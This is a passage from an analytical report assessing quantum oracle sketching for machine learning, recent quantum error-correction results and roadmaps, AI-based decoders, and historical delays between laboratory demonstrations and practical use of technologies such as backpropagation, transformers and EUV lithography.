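| 10⁹ | 30 | 10¹² | 6 days | 12.5 kilobytes | 125 megabytes |
| 10¹² | 40 | 10¹⁵ | 16 years | 12.5 megabytes | 125 gigabytes |
| 10¹⁵ | 50 | 10¹⁸ | 16,000 years | 12.5 gigabytes | 125 terabytes |
| 10¹⁸ | 60 | 10²¹ | 16 million years | 12.5 terabytes | 125 petabytes |

The saving in size is exponential, since each thousandfold increase in data adds only ten qubits. But a phone could hold the billion-entry table, and if the data were large enough to be expensive to store, the quantum computer would need thousands of years to read the stream. Zhao and colleagues note that sketching consists largely of operations that can run in any order, which might allow many of them to run in parallel. That could greatly reduce the time, though the extra quantum hardware would offset some of the saving in size.

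A classical computer with enough memory is also likely to finish first. It needs each entry only once, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ random samples for a billion entries, a fiftieth of what the quantum computer needs. Zhao's team doesn't dispute this. Its theorem compares the quantum computer with classical machines too small to hold the data, and the team acknowledges that a machine large enough to store everything could also simulate the small quantum computer.

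Haimeng Zhao, the paper's lead author, writes in the Quantum Frontiers blog post *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* that 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine built from every atom in the observable universe. This is the most quoted claim about the work, but Zhao immediately adds that it would require a dataset and a processing time on the same scale. A computer that had read a billion samples a second since the Big Bang would have read about 4 × 10²⁶, far fewer than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe.

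His more practical example is the Large Hadron Collider, which produces petabytes of data an hour and keeps perhaps one event in 100,000. This is the right sort of problem because the data are fresh and storage is the bottleneck. The difficulty is speed, since even one petabyte an hour is about 280 billion bytes a second. A quantum computer performing two million operations a second would have to absorb 140,000 bytes in each operation.

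### Film reviews and blood cells

Zhao's team tested the idea on four public datasets. The two main tests were classifying film reviews as positive or negative and telling blood cell types apart by their gene activity. The other two datasets contained newsgroup posts and chemical compounds. Quantum oracle sketching matched the performance of classical methods with fewer than 60 logical qubits. Classical streaming methods needed a machine roughly 10,000 times larger, and methods that store the data needed one roughly a million times larger.

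The qubit count comes from a formula. In an invented example with 50,000 reviews and 100,000 different words, the most common of which appears in 30,000 reviews, the formula gives 54 qubits, plus one ordinary stored number. Doubling all three figures adds three qubits. A classical streaming method stores one number per word, or 100,000 numbers in the original example.

Nobody ran the circuits on quantum hardware, and 60 qubits are too many to simulate. The quantum method provably approaches the exact solution given enough samples, so the team calculated that solution on a classical computer and credited the quantum method with its accuracy. The team did simulate the sketching step, for tables with up to 1,000 entries, and the errors closely followed the predicted formula. The experiments therefore measure how much accuracy a classical model loses when it has too little memory to give every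 word its own weight, but they don't directly show how well a quantum computer would classify reviews.

An early version of the paper shrank the classical models by discarding rare words. A later version instead merges words at random into a smaller number of groups, a standard way to save memory, and adds two algorithms that track the most useful words. The better of these algorithms raised accuracy by up to 7 percentage points at medium sizes but by only 0.2 at the largest. The classical models still needed more than 10,000 stored numbers to match the quantum method on three datasets, and more than 2,000 on the fourth. The choice of classical method matters, since keeping a random subset of words gave accuracy up to 19 points lower on the film reviews than merging them. The team left methods tailored to each dataset for future work.

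The absolute amounts are again small. Six orders of magnitude more than 60 is 60 million numbers, which fit in 240 megabytes at four bytes each. The comparison also treats one logical qubit as equal to one stored number, although a logical qubit requires many physical qubits and constant error correction. *On the Optimality and Generalization of Quantum Oracle Sketching* (2026), a preprint from a group called QDR Labs, also criticises this accounting but extends the method.

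### The cost in samples

The later version limits its experimental claims to memory and makes the large assumption that both methods get as many samples as they need. Zhao's team expects the quantum method to need many more passes through the data than classical streaming, which came close to its final accuracy within tens of passes. If the quantum signal for a typical review is about 1 in 10,000, a simple readout would take roughly 10⁸ passes. For 50,000 reviews, that is 5 × 10¹² readings. At two million readings a second, this would take a month, or eight years if error correction slowed the machine a hundredfold. A laptop can train a linear classifier on the same reviews in seconds. The team warns that such estimates may be too pessimistic, because a classifier can get the label right without an accurate calculation, and wants simulations of complete circuits to find out.

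Repeated passes also undermine the saving in memory, because someone has to store the reviews to stream them again. Researchers usually leave that storage out when they measure a streaming algorithm's memory use, which is reasonable for a sensor that continuously produces new data but not for a fixed collection of text.

The 60-qubit figure also covers only one prediction at a time. Measuring the quantum state destroys it, so the computer has to repeat the whole procedure with fresh samples for each further review. Voronova proves that this overhead can't always be avoided. In a related problem, a single quantum message used to answer m separate requests needs a number of qubits proportional to m. Zhao's readout method is meant to avoid this by producing a reusable classical model, but the experiments didn't use that method.

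### Keeping the quantum state alive

*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) examines what a real machine would have to do. It must preserve the quantum state through the entire stream, including any time spent waiting for data. In the paper's worked example, the state must last through 10¹² updates, and to keep the total error below 0.1, each update can fail no more than about once in 10¹³ times. The QDR Labs preprint gives a noise threshold of the same form, ε²/(NQ²).

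Each update can also take many elementary gates, because turning the amplitude of one entry out of a billion involves all 30 qubits in its label. And new samples have to control a quantum computation that is already running, whereas users of current machines normally submit a finished circuit and wait for the result.

Markidis avoided the last problem by having a classical computer collect the samples first and compile them into a circuit. Merging repeated updates to the same entry reduced the number of gates. He tested this on a search for related DNA sequences, representing each sequence by how often each possible short string of letters appeared in it. Relatively few samples were enough for good results, but the circuits were still too deep for current devices. Compiling in advance also loses the proven memory advantage, because the classical computer has to store a description of the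 circuit.

In *Quantum Computers Could Revolutionize AI*, an essay published soon after the paper, Amit Hagar accepts the mathematics but calls the result a memory compression, not a speedup, for a machine that doesn't exist. He thinks the catch is that the paper extrapolates to larger devices, in the words of its first version, "while ignoring the exponential runtime overhead". This is less damaging than it sounds, because the running time is exponential in the number of qubits, which grows only with the logarithm of the data. The running time is therefore roughly proportional to the amount of data, and any computer that reads all the data faces the same growth. The more serious problem is how slowly a quantum computer would process each sample.

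### The distance from language models

Memory is a bottleneck in AI, but the exponential saving has been proven only for linear rules, and a language model learns many layers of nonlinear operations. A linear classifier for reviews gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. The team removed common words from the text with a standard tool whose list includes "not", so the classifier treats "good" and "not good" alike. AI developers use simple classifiers of this kind to filter training text, but those already fit in the memory of one ordinary computer.

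Other researchers have begun to extend the method. *Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral Estimation* (November 2026) applies it to properties of networks of connected points. This is still far from training a transformer, and nobody has shown that training one involves a step where the classical query count exceeds the square of the quantum count, as the memory argument requires.

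Zhao writes in his Quantum Frontiers post that the results "do not yet imply immediate utility" for large language models. He compares quantum AI today to machine learning before deep learning, when researchers relied on methods they could analyse because they lacked the computers to experiment freely. Deep networks turned out to work far better than theory had predicted, and quantum models might do the same on large, reliable machines. But researchers could already train small neural networks and watch them improve with size. Small quantum networks have so far performed worse than their classical counterparts, and the theory of barren plateaus suggests that many of them will become harder to train as they grow.

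## How near quantum computers of the required size are

Only a large, reliable quantum computer could show whether quantum models improve with size, as classical networks did. Current machines manage a few thousand operations on pairs of qubits before errors ruin the result. In a December 2025 talk, *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (Quantum Frontiers), the physicist John Preskill says a wide range of scientific and commercial uses will need billions or trillions of these operations.

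### Why qubits fail

A physical qubit may be a superconducting circuit, an ion (an electrically charged atom) held by electric fields, or a neutral atom held by laser light. Heat, vibration and stray signals disturb all three, and the pulses that operate on them are never perfectly accurate. An error can turn a 0 into a 1 or reverse the sign of an amplitude, which disrupts later interference. A qubit can also leak into a state that represents neither 0 nor 1. The barium ions in Helios, a computer built by Quantinuum, have eight closely spaced energy levels, and only two of them represent 0 and 1. An ion that leaks into one of the other six disrupts the operations it takes part in.

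On the best machines, an operation on two qubits fails about once in a thousand times. At that rate, a circuit with 1,000 such operations runs without error 37 percent of the time, one with 10,000 does so about once in 22,000 attempts, and one with a billion has virtually no chance of doing so.

### How a code protects a qubit

An error-correcting code spreads the state of one logical qubit over several physical qubits. Engineers can't keep spare copies of a qubit instead, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state.

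In the simplest code, 000 stands for a logical 0 and 111 for a logical 1. A logical qubit with amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8 becomes three physical qubits with amplitude 0.6 for 000 and 0.8 for 111. If the middle qubit flips, these become the amplitudes for 010 and 101. The machine then measures whether the first two qubits match and whether the last two match. Neither pair matches in 010 or 101, so the middle qubit must have flipped, and the machine can flip it back. The measurements don't reveal whether the logical value is 0 or 1, so the superposition survives.

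This code fails when two qubits flip, which happens about 0.03 percent of the time if each qubit flips 1 percent of the time. It also cannot detect sign reversals, so practical codes use more qubits and a second set of checks. The machine repeats the checks in rounds, and a classical program called a decoder works out which errors most probably occurred.

The distance of a code, d, is the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can change the logical state without affecting any check. A distance-3 code can correct any single error, a distance-5 code any two, and a distance-7 code any three.

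A larger code also has more parts that can fail. If the physical error rate p is above a threshold, p_th, enlarging the code adds errors faster than it corrects them. Below the threshold, the logical error rate p_L follows

p_L ∝ (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2)

because it takes at least (d + 1)/2 physical errors to defeat the code, and each further error needed makes failure less likely by the same factor. Raising the distance by two therefore divides the logical error rate by Λ = p_th/p, the suppression factor. The number of qubits grows only with d², so a modest increase in hardware gives an exponential fall in errors.

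### From Willow to Helios

Google's Willow chip passed this test in December 2024. According to Discover's *Quantum Computing Is Beginning to Take Shape*, this was when adding qubits began to make a quantum computer more accurate. HackerNoon's *Quantum Computers* gives the logical error rate at distance 7 as about 0.14 percent per round. Google's paper in *Nature* reports a suppression factor of 2.14.

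In November 2026 the press reported a much lower error rate. Hughes (2026), in *A new record in quantum error correction*, wrote that Helios had only 5 "uncorrectable errors" per million rounds, against 772 for Willow. These are logical errors, which remain after decoding. The reports were based on *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026), which Quantinuum's team had posted in October and which had not been peer reviewed when the reports appeared.

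In each run, the team stored a logical qubit for 20 rounds and then read it out. At distance 3 the stored value was wrong in 178 of 15,840 runs, at distance 5 in 17 of 21,600, and at distance 7 in 3 of 29,000. The suppression factor was 12, give or take about 2 or 3. The headline figure is therefore based on three failures, and the paper's 68 percent interval runs from 3 to 9 errors per million rounds. Even at the top of that range, Helios's error rate is far below Willow's.

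The table extends both results to larger codes, assuming the suppression factors stay at 12 and 2.14. Only the distance-7 row contains measurements. The table omits the four extra qubits Google used to deal with leakage.

| Code distance | Qubits per logical qubit, Helios | Logical errors per round, Helios | Qubits per logical qubit, Willow | Logical errors per round, Willow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
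| 7 | 73 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 97 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |
| 11 | 181 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 241 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 15 | 337 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 449 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 21 | 661 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 881 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |

At distance 21, Willow's design would be about as reliable as Helios is at distance 7. To get below one error in a trillion rounds, Willow's design would need distance 63 and nearly 8,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, while Helios would need 661. The extrapolation could fail if rare events that damage many qubits at once keep the error rate from falling below some level. Lavasani and colleagues leave the search for such a limit to future work.

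Much of the improvement came from correcting leakage, in which ions stray from the energy levels used for computation. Laser pulses returned these ions to their working levels while the machine was moving and cooling the ions anyway, so the pulses took no extra time. At code distance 5, they cut the logical error rate eightfold.

The team also ran sequences of logical operations on pairs of logical qubits, which is harder than storing them. At distance 5 the error rate was 7 in 100,000 per operation, about a fourteenth of the rate for unprotected qubits. At distance 3 the code barely helped. Helios has 98 ions, too few for two distance-7 qubits, which would need 146. All these operations were of the Clifford type, which an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently however many there are. A useful quantum algorithm also needs T gates, which are harder to protect, and the team has yet to show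 them working at these error rates.

### Other results of 2025 and 2026

IBM, which uses superconducting qubits, announced in July 2026 that it and the University of Chicago had met the criteria for quantum advantage (IBM, 2026). *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of the experiment, in which a circuit of 64 encoded qubits ran on 76 physical ones, with 2,336 two-qubit operations and 314 T gates. The encoding lowered the effective error rate of an operation tenfold, to about 2 in 10,000.

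But this code only detects errors. The team discarded every run in which a check failed and kept about 4 in every 10,000, which left 1,389 samples from 14.5 minutes of work. If the circuit had twice as many operations, the team would keep roughly the square of that fraction, so the same number of runs would yield about half a sample on average. The method therefore can't reach billions of operations, as the team acknowledges.

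IBM has already had to revise the experiment behind its claim of quantum advantage once. An earlier version arranged the qubits in a line, and other researchers simulated it in about 159 hours of H100 time, which costs a few hundred dollars to rent. UA.News' *IBM completes complex quantum computation in 15 minutes*, which reports 70 logical qubits and 468 T gates, apparently describes that version. IBM's team has since closed the line into a ring, which prevents that method of simulation, though the task itself has no practical use.

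Quantum computers have run more interesting computations without error correction. Preskill describes simulations of the Fermi-Hubbard model on Google's and Quantinuum's machines, with over 4,000 two-qubit operations on a grid of 6 × 6 sites. A grid that size is too large to simulate exactly on a classical computer, and the approximate classical methods disagreed with the quantum results. He thinks substantially larger grids will require error correction.

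Helios has also run a more compact code. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) reports that encoding two logical qubits in 20 physical qubits instead of 10 reduced the error rate 4.5-fold. The team tested only one type of stored state, the one it expected to perform worse. Oxford Ionics, another ion-trap company, has demonstrated a two-qubit operation that fails once in 10,000 times, but as of November 2025 it had not done so in a large programmable machine.

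Neutral-atom machines have the most qubits, with arrays of thousands. Dolev Bluvstein and colleagues at Harvard used up to 448 atoms to show errors falling by a factor of about 2.1 as the code grew, though over only four rounds of checks. Preskill says these machines still lag in accuracy, and they need a steady supply of new atoms because some escape during a long computation. The machines can move atoms so that any two qubits can interact, which allows codes that need fewer physical qubits.

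### Need against supply

The first three rows of the table are estimates of what particular tasks need. The film-review row is the learning task from Zhao's team, with a rough running time based on a simple readout. The chemistry row is for FeMoco and comes from a 2021 study by Joonho Lee and colleagues. The encryption row is for breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key and comes from a 2025 estimate by Craig Gidney of Google. These last two rows count Toffoli gates, three-qubit operations that account for most of the computing resources needed.

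| | Logical qubits | Operations | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to classify film reviews | under 60 | about 5 trillion | one month to eight years |
| Needed for FeMoco | about 2,200 | 5 billion to 32 billion | under four days |
| Needed to break a 2,048-bit key | about 1,400 | about 6.5 billion | under a week |
| Helios, October 2026 | 1 at distance 7 | about 200,000 rounds per logical error | 20 rounds per run |
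| IBM, revised 2026 experiment | 64, with errors detected but not corrected | 2,336 two-qubit, 314 T | 14.5 minutes for 1,389 samples |
| IBM's Starling, planned for 2029 | 200 | 100 million | not stated |

The learning task needs the fewest qubits but by far the most operations, so 60 logical qubits alone would not be enough to run it. Starling would have enough qubits, but the task needs 50,000 times as many operations as it could run. The encryption key would require seven times as many qubits and 65 times as many operations as Starling would provide.

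The number of qubits required is also falling without any change in hardware. In 2019, Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking the key would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney's new estimate is under a million at the same physical error rate of one in a thousand. Preskill credits the reduction to approximate arithmetic that needs fewer logical qubits, denser storage for idle ones, and T and Toffoli gates that use fewer resources. The approximation makes each attempt less likely to succeed, so the whole computation takes a few times longer.

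Companies' estimates of what rival machines would need deserve caution. According to UA.News' *Quantinuum claims quantum error correction record*, Quantinuum expects to get 100 logical qubits from 30,000 ions and says that a superconducting machine would need 900,000 qubits to match that. Gidney's design gets about 1,400 logical qubits from a similar number of superconducting qubits, so Quantinuum must be assuming a much stricter error target or a much less efficient design.

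### Why the number of qubits misleads

Helios can use its 98 ions to encode six logical qubits at distance 3, two at distance 5 or one at distance 7. The single distance-7 qubit is about a hundred times as reliable as each of the six distance-3 qubits. A count of logical qubits therefore means little without an error rate, and a count of physical qubits means even less. In BetaKit's *Has quantum computing reached an inflection point?*, Sam Stanwyck of Nvidia gives the example of a simulation with about 65,000 qubits that barely interacted and ran only briefly before errors began.

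Some researchers are trying to agree on better measures. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) rates a machine by the largest circuit it can run within a fixed limit on errors. Microsoft and the start-up Qolab have set four conditions for a scalable logical qubit, and Ivezic's *Scalable Logical Qubits* (2026) tests ten published studies against them.

Speed matters as much as reliability. A round of checks takes about a microsecond on some solid-state machines and about a millisecond on neutral-atom ones, so a billion rounds take 17 minutes on the former and 12 days on the latter. The running times for FeMoco and the encryption key assume the faster rate. At the slower rate, a week-long computation would take 19 years, although Preskill points out that moving atoms can reduce the number of rounds. Ion traps are also slow, which partly offsets Helios's lead in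 accuracy. The estimated 10¹³-fold slowdown relative to a GPU assumes a fast superconducting machine and would be worse on neutral-atom or ion-trap machines.

### Company plans, and how earlier ones turned out

IBM plans to build Starling around quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) codes, in which one group of physical qubits protects many logical ones. CBINEWS's *量子计算离实用还有多远？* (2026) reports IBM's claim that these codes need about a tenth of the overhead of the surface code, which Willow uses. But qLDPC codes require connections between distant qubits and more complicated decoding, and nobody has yet shown the saving in a large machine working on a real problem.

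In 2020 IBM promised chips with 127 qubits in 2021, 433 in 2022 and 1,121 in 2023, and it unveiled all three on time. It then dropped a plan for a system of over 4,000 qubits in 2025 and concentrated on smaller chips with fewer errors. That was probably wise, but the targets IBM met on time were for the number of qubits, which is easier to improve than the error rate.

Quantinuum introduced Helios in November 2025, the year planned in its roadmap, and plans a fully error-corrected machine called Apollo for 2029. Google said in 2021 that it aimed to build a useful error-corrected computer by 2029. It has since met its milestone for a first logical qubit and gone well beyond it with Willow, but it has given few dates for the remaining steps, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it is on schedule.

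The neutral-atom company QuEra has promised thousands of error-corrected, or logical, qubits by 2029 (Mitchell, 2026, *Quantum Computing Startup QuEra Says It Will Leapfrog Everyone*). In January 2024, it planned to reach 100 logical qubits in 2026. CBINEWS reported on 30 November 2026 that systems running anything like an algorithm still had from a few to a little over ten. QuEra will miss its 2026 target unless it has an unannounced machine.

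### Independent judgments

Scott Aaronson has become more optimistic. On a November 2024 panel, recorded in *Future of Quantum Computing* (Aaronson, Childs and colleagues, 2025), he thought it realistic to expect scientifically interesting simulations that classical computers can't do within a decade. A year later he wrote on his blog that it was a "live possibility" that a fault-tolerant quantum computer (one that computes reliably despite errors) would run Shor's algorithm before the next US presidential election, in November 2028. That is weaker than a forecast, and he didn't say how large a number the machine would factor, so factoring 15 with logical qubits would count even though it wouldn't threaten encryption.

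The US defence research agency DARPA runs a programme that examines companies' designs in detail. Its head, Joe Altepeter, said in December 2025 that it was "more likely than not" that someone would build an industrially useful quantum computer. Jacobs reports in *Quantum computing made measurable progress toward real-world use in 2025* that after six months the programme had found "huge obstacles" for every design but nothing that ruled any of them out. DARPA's evaluators can see confidential plans, so theirs is probably the best-informed outside opinion. The programme's target date is 2033, later than most of the companies' own.

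Preskill expects dramatic progress towards large error-corrected machines by about 2030 but doesn't say they will be finished by then. Dan Olds of The Register was more sceptical after a supercomputing conference in November 2026. According to elbalad.news' summary of his analysis, *الحوسبة الكمومية تحتاج خمس سنوات على الأقل للتفوق على الحواسيب الفائقة*, quantum computers are at least five years from outperforming supercomputers. He estimates that basic scientific modelling needs 100 to 500 logical qubits, each made from 500 to 2,000 physical qubits, for a total of 50,000 to a million physical qubits. With the overhead that Helios's results suggest, the lower end would be closer to 30,000, still about 300 times as many as Helios has.

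These opinions are compatible if the first machines are small. A computer with a few hundred logical qubits around 2030 would be a great achievement and might do useful physics, but by the estimates in the table it couldn't simulate FeMoco or run any of the proposed methods for training neural networks.

### How AI is helping

AI's clearest contribution is to decoding. Finding the best correction is very hard in general, and the decoder must keep pace with the machine, because T gates often can't proceed until the decoder has processed the latest checks. AlphaQubit, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, is a neural network that learns a particular chip's pattern of errors from examples. On data from Google's Sycamore chip, it made 30 percent fewer errors than a fast standard decoder and 6 percent fewer than a very accurate but slow one. AlphaQubit was too slow for live use, but Tomašev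 and colleagues report that its successor, AlphaQubit 2, handles larger codes and takes less than a microsecond per round.

The Helios experiment shows that a neural decoder isn't always the better choice. Lavasani's team trained two neural decoders on simulated data, and both processed a round in about half a millisecond or less on an H100, roughly ten times as fast as the machine produced the data. But at distance 5 they failed in 37 and 29 runs, while the most accurate conventional decoder failed in 17. Their suppression factors were 7 and 8, compared with 12 for that conventional decoder. A second conventional decoder, Frontier, was nearly as accurate as the best one and fast enough to keep up with the machine. The record of 5 errors per million came from a conventional decoder run after the experiment had finished.

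AI can also keep the hardware tuned. The settings of a quantum chip drift, and engineers normally stop to recalibrate it. In 2025 Volodymyr Sivak and colleagues at Google trained a reinforcement-learning program on the results of the error checks to adjust the settings during operation. The program made the logical error rate 3.5 times as stable when they deliberately introduced drift. The 772 errors per million reported for Willow in the press appear to come from this work, which combined the tuning program with newer decoders. If so, Google roughly halved the 2024 error rate, and AI accounts for at least part of the improvement.

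The gains from designing codes with AI are harder to measure. A good code has to protect many logical qubits with few physical ones, suit hardware that someone can build, allow fast operations and be quick to decode. Reinforcement learning and AI agents have found efficient candidates among the enormous number of possible designs. Tomašev and colleagues think such searches could bring logical quantum computing sooner and make its operations orders of magnitude faster, but they call this speculative. The twelvefold saving from the circuit that Claude designed in October 2026 is more definite, but it applies to one step of one algorithm, and nobody has a machine large enough to run it.

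## How long laboratory results take to reach practical use

A quantum computer that works in 2029 could still take years to become useful in AI. ASML, a Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, began developing extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in 1997. Jos Benschop, who started the programme, expected volume production by 2006, but the first products came in 2019, according to ASML's own account, *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022).

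A technology reaches practical use in four stages. Someone has the idea, and then a laboratory builds a small version that works. Later, a team demonstrates it on a job of the size users need, though perhaps too slowly or expensively for daily work. Finally, it enters routine use. The delay to practical use is the time from the first demonstration to routine use.

### Backpropagation and graphics processors

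Backpropagation calculates how to adjust each weight during training. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that networks could learn useful features this way, according to Hsu (2025) in the Computer History Museum article *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. They had rediscovered the method, which Hooker (2020) says was invented in 1963.

Neural networks couldn't reliably beat other methods until 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. It cut the error rate by about 10 percentage points, according to *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Alex Krizhevsky trained it on two graphics cards in his bedroom.

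Neural networks were slow to reach practical use largely because they needed more computing power than was available. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained a plain network on a GPU with ordinary backpropagation. It misread only 35 of 10,000 digits, beating much more complicated methods. Training took 114.5 hours. The team measured an ordinary processor as about 40 times slower, so the same training would have taken it six months. They estimated that the computing power a euro buys had grown by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. Even at the lower rate, a machine of the same price in 1986 would have taken about 800 years.

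GPUs were also slow to reach practical use. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) cites a network that ran 20 times faster on a GPU in 2004. But programmers had to rewrite their calculations as graphics operations until 2007, when Nvidia released CUDA, which let them use a language similar to C. Researchers also lacked large collections of labelled images until 2009, when Fei-Fei Li's team at Stanford completed ImageNet, which was several orders of magnitude larger than earlier collections.

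*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) places the field's switch to deep learning between 2009 and 2012, because speech researchers had begun to change methods before AlexNet appeared in 2012. Depending on the dates chosen, backpropagation took 23 to 49 years to come into wide use.

### Transformers and mixtures of experts

The transformer reached practical use much faster. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) and tested it mainly on translation. Google put a transformer called BERT into its search engine in 2019. GPT-3 showed in 2020 what a much larger one could do, and ChatGPT brought transformers to a mass audience in 2022. The chips, programming tools and training text were all available in 2017, so developers mainly needed larger training runs and a way to make the models follow instructions.

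Mixture-of-experts models took over 30 years to reach wide use, even though they are software. These models split some of their layers into separate "experts", and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek V3, for example, uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, around 5 percent of the total. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and colleagues described the idea in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), and Noam Shazeer and colleagues used it to build networks of up to 137 billion parameters in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017). Leading developers adopted it widely from about 2023. Skipping most of a network saves little when the network is small, so the technique was of little use until networks became very large. Developers also had to learn to spread the experts across many chips without overloading some of them.

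### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Lithography prints circuits on silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer details. Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese company NTT, made his first pattern with what we now call extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light in 1985. Kinoshita (2005) recalls that when he reported it in 1986, people tended to treat it as "a big fish story". By 1990 AT&T had printed details as small as 50 nanometres, according to *EUV Lithography*, a summary of the technology's development.

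EUV lithography could print fine patterns almost 30 years before anyone sold a product made with it. Chipmakers were waiting for the machines to become fast and reliable. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines need a vacuum and near-perfect mirrors. They produce the light by hitting 50,000 droplets of tin a second with a laser. ASML needed 250 watts of light to print 125 wafers an hour, but in 2012 the sources produced 7 to 10 watts.

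If speed rises in proportion to power, a machine with a 10-watt source prints 5 wafers an hour. A machine cost about $120 million in 2010. Spread over five years of continuous running, that is about $550 per wafer exposure at 5 wafers an hour, or $22 at 125. Chipmakers also needed nearly defect-free masks (the templates for the circuit), because a flaw in a mask can ruin every chip it prints.

*Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) reports that Intel approved $200 million for the technology in 1992 and later led a group that paid US national laboratories $250 million. In 2012, when ASML was short of cash, Intel, Samsung and TSMC committed $6 billion between them. Even after ASML shipped its first production machine in 2013, chipmakers needed six more years to adapt their masks, chemicals and design software.

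The next version reached mass production much sooner, since improving a technology that factories already use takes far less time than introducing one. In 2022 ASML expected chipmakers to use its improved "High-NA" machines for mass production in 2025, and the trade news site Evertiq reported that Intel had started doing so by July 2026.

### The delays compared

The table's dates for quantum computing come from de Wolf's lecture notes. They start with Shor's algorithm, although physicists had proposed quantum computers earlier.

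| Technology | Idea | First demonstration | Useful scale | Routine use | Mainly waiting for | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1963 | 1986 | 2012 | soon after 2012 | computation, data | Hooker; Hsu |
| GPUs for neural networks | by 2004 | 2004 | 2010–2012 | soon after 2012 | programming tools, data | *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*; Cireşan and colleagues |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | larger training runs, instruction-following | Vaswani and colleagues; Hsu |
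| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 1991 | 2017 | about 2023 | very large networks, software | Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues; Shazeer and colleagues |
| EUV lithography | early 1980s | 1985 | 2008 | 2019 | brighter light, fewer defects | Kinoshita; VerWey; Hofman |
| Quantum computing | 1994 | 2001 | not yet | not yet | lower error rates, more qubits | de Wolf |

The delays range from 5 to 34 years, and quantum computing's is 25 years so far. The two technologies with the shortest delays relied on manufacturing that others had already paid for. Video games had created the market for GPUs, and transformers ran on chips already used for other neural networks. Quantum computers have no such market, but in-memory and fixed-weight chips can use parts of the existing chip industry.

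### Technologies that never arrived

This table could suggest that a good idea always succeeds if people wait long enough. But I picked five of the six because they succeeded. -- 

Rivals that failed have no row in it.

In 1997 a task force from SEMATECH, a US industry group, ranked the possible successors to existing lithography by how likely they were to succeed. VerWey reports that it put EUV fourth, behind X-ray, electron and ion methods. In 2005 a conference speaker predicted, "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." None of the three methods ranked above EUV reached mass production. Canon gave up on the X-ray method in 2001 and Nikon on the electron method in 2005.

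A forecaster in 1997 would therefore have faced four candidates, of which EUV arrived 22 years later and the other three never did. EUV's long delay is not evidence of how likely the others were to succeed. AI hardware also has failures that are easy to overlook, such as ETANN, an analog chip for small neural networks that Intel made around 1990 and that had no lasting effect on the field. EUV's success after 34 years shows that quantum computing could still succeed after a long delay, but not that it is likely to.

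### Incumbents and the hardware lottery

EUV also had to compete with older machines that used deep ultraviolet light. Engineers kept finding ways to print finer details with them, which made EUV less urgent. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip takes 34 lithography steps with the older machines and 9 with EUV. The older machines were slower and more expensive per chip, but chipmakers already owned them and knew how to use them.

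Existing chips also influence which ideas researchers pursue. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks, which need parallel arithmetic that ordinary processors do slowly. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same job with four GPUs and two ordinary cores.

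Available hardware now favours neural networks. According to Hooker, a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, so designers concentrate on calculations they expect customers to need for years, above all matrix multiplication. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and other AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips tuned for transformers could similarly hold back text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage in several rounds.

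The hardware lottery is hard to test because nobody can rerun history with different chips. Capsule networks, for example, might have failed on any hardware. But the available hardware does affect which ideas succeed. It helped the transformer, which processes all the tokens of a training passage in parallel, while an LSTM has to process them in order. Comparisons that count only FLOP don't capture this advantage.

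Practical uses for quantum machine learning are especially hard to find because researchers can't experiment freely without large quantum computers. In a 2024 panel discussion published with colleagues, Aaronson noted that researchers had found no quantum algorithm as important as Shor's or Grover's in 30 years. A second delay could therefore begin once the hardware works, while researchers find out what it is good for. For GPUs, five years passed between CUDA and AlexNet, even though researchers had been experimenting with small neural networks for decades.

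### A moving target

A rival technology has to beat the systems in use when it arrives. If training computation keeps growing fivefold each year, the largest training run in five years will use about 3,100 times (5⁵) as much computation as today's largest. A new machine that could match today's largest run would then provide only about 0.03 percent of the computation used in the leading one.

But most of that growth doesn't affect a rival's cost advantage. The table breaks the growth down using the earlier Epoch AI estimates of training inputs.

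| What grows | Growth per year | Growth over five years | Reduces a rival's cost advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the chips used | 2.4 times | 80 times | No |
| Length of the training run | 1.4 times | 5.4 times | No |
| Performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 7.3 times | Yes |
| Training computation | 5 times | about 3,100 times | Only by 7.3 times |

If a new chip has a tenfold price advantage over GPUs, spending 80 times as much on chips leaves that advantage unchanged, because the money can buy either kind. Five years of better GPUs reduce it to about 1.4 times. In general, an advantage of A times disappears after

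t = ln A / ln 1.49

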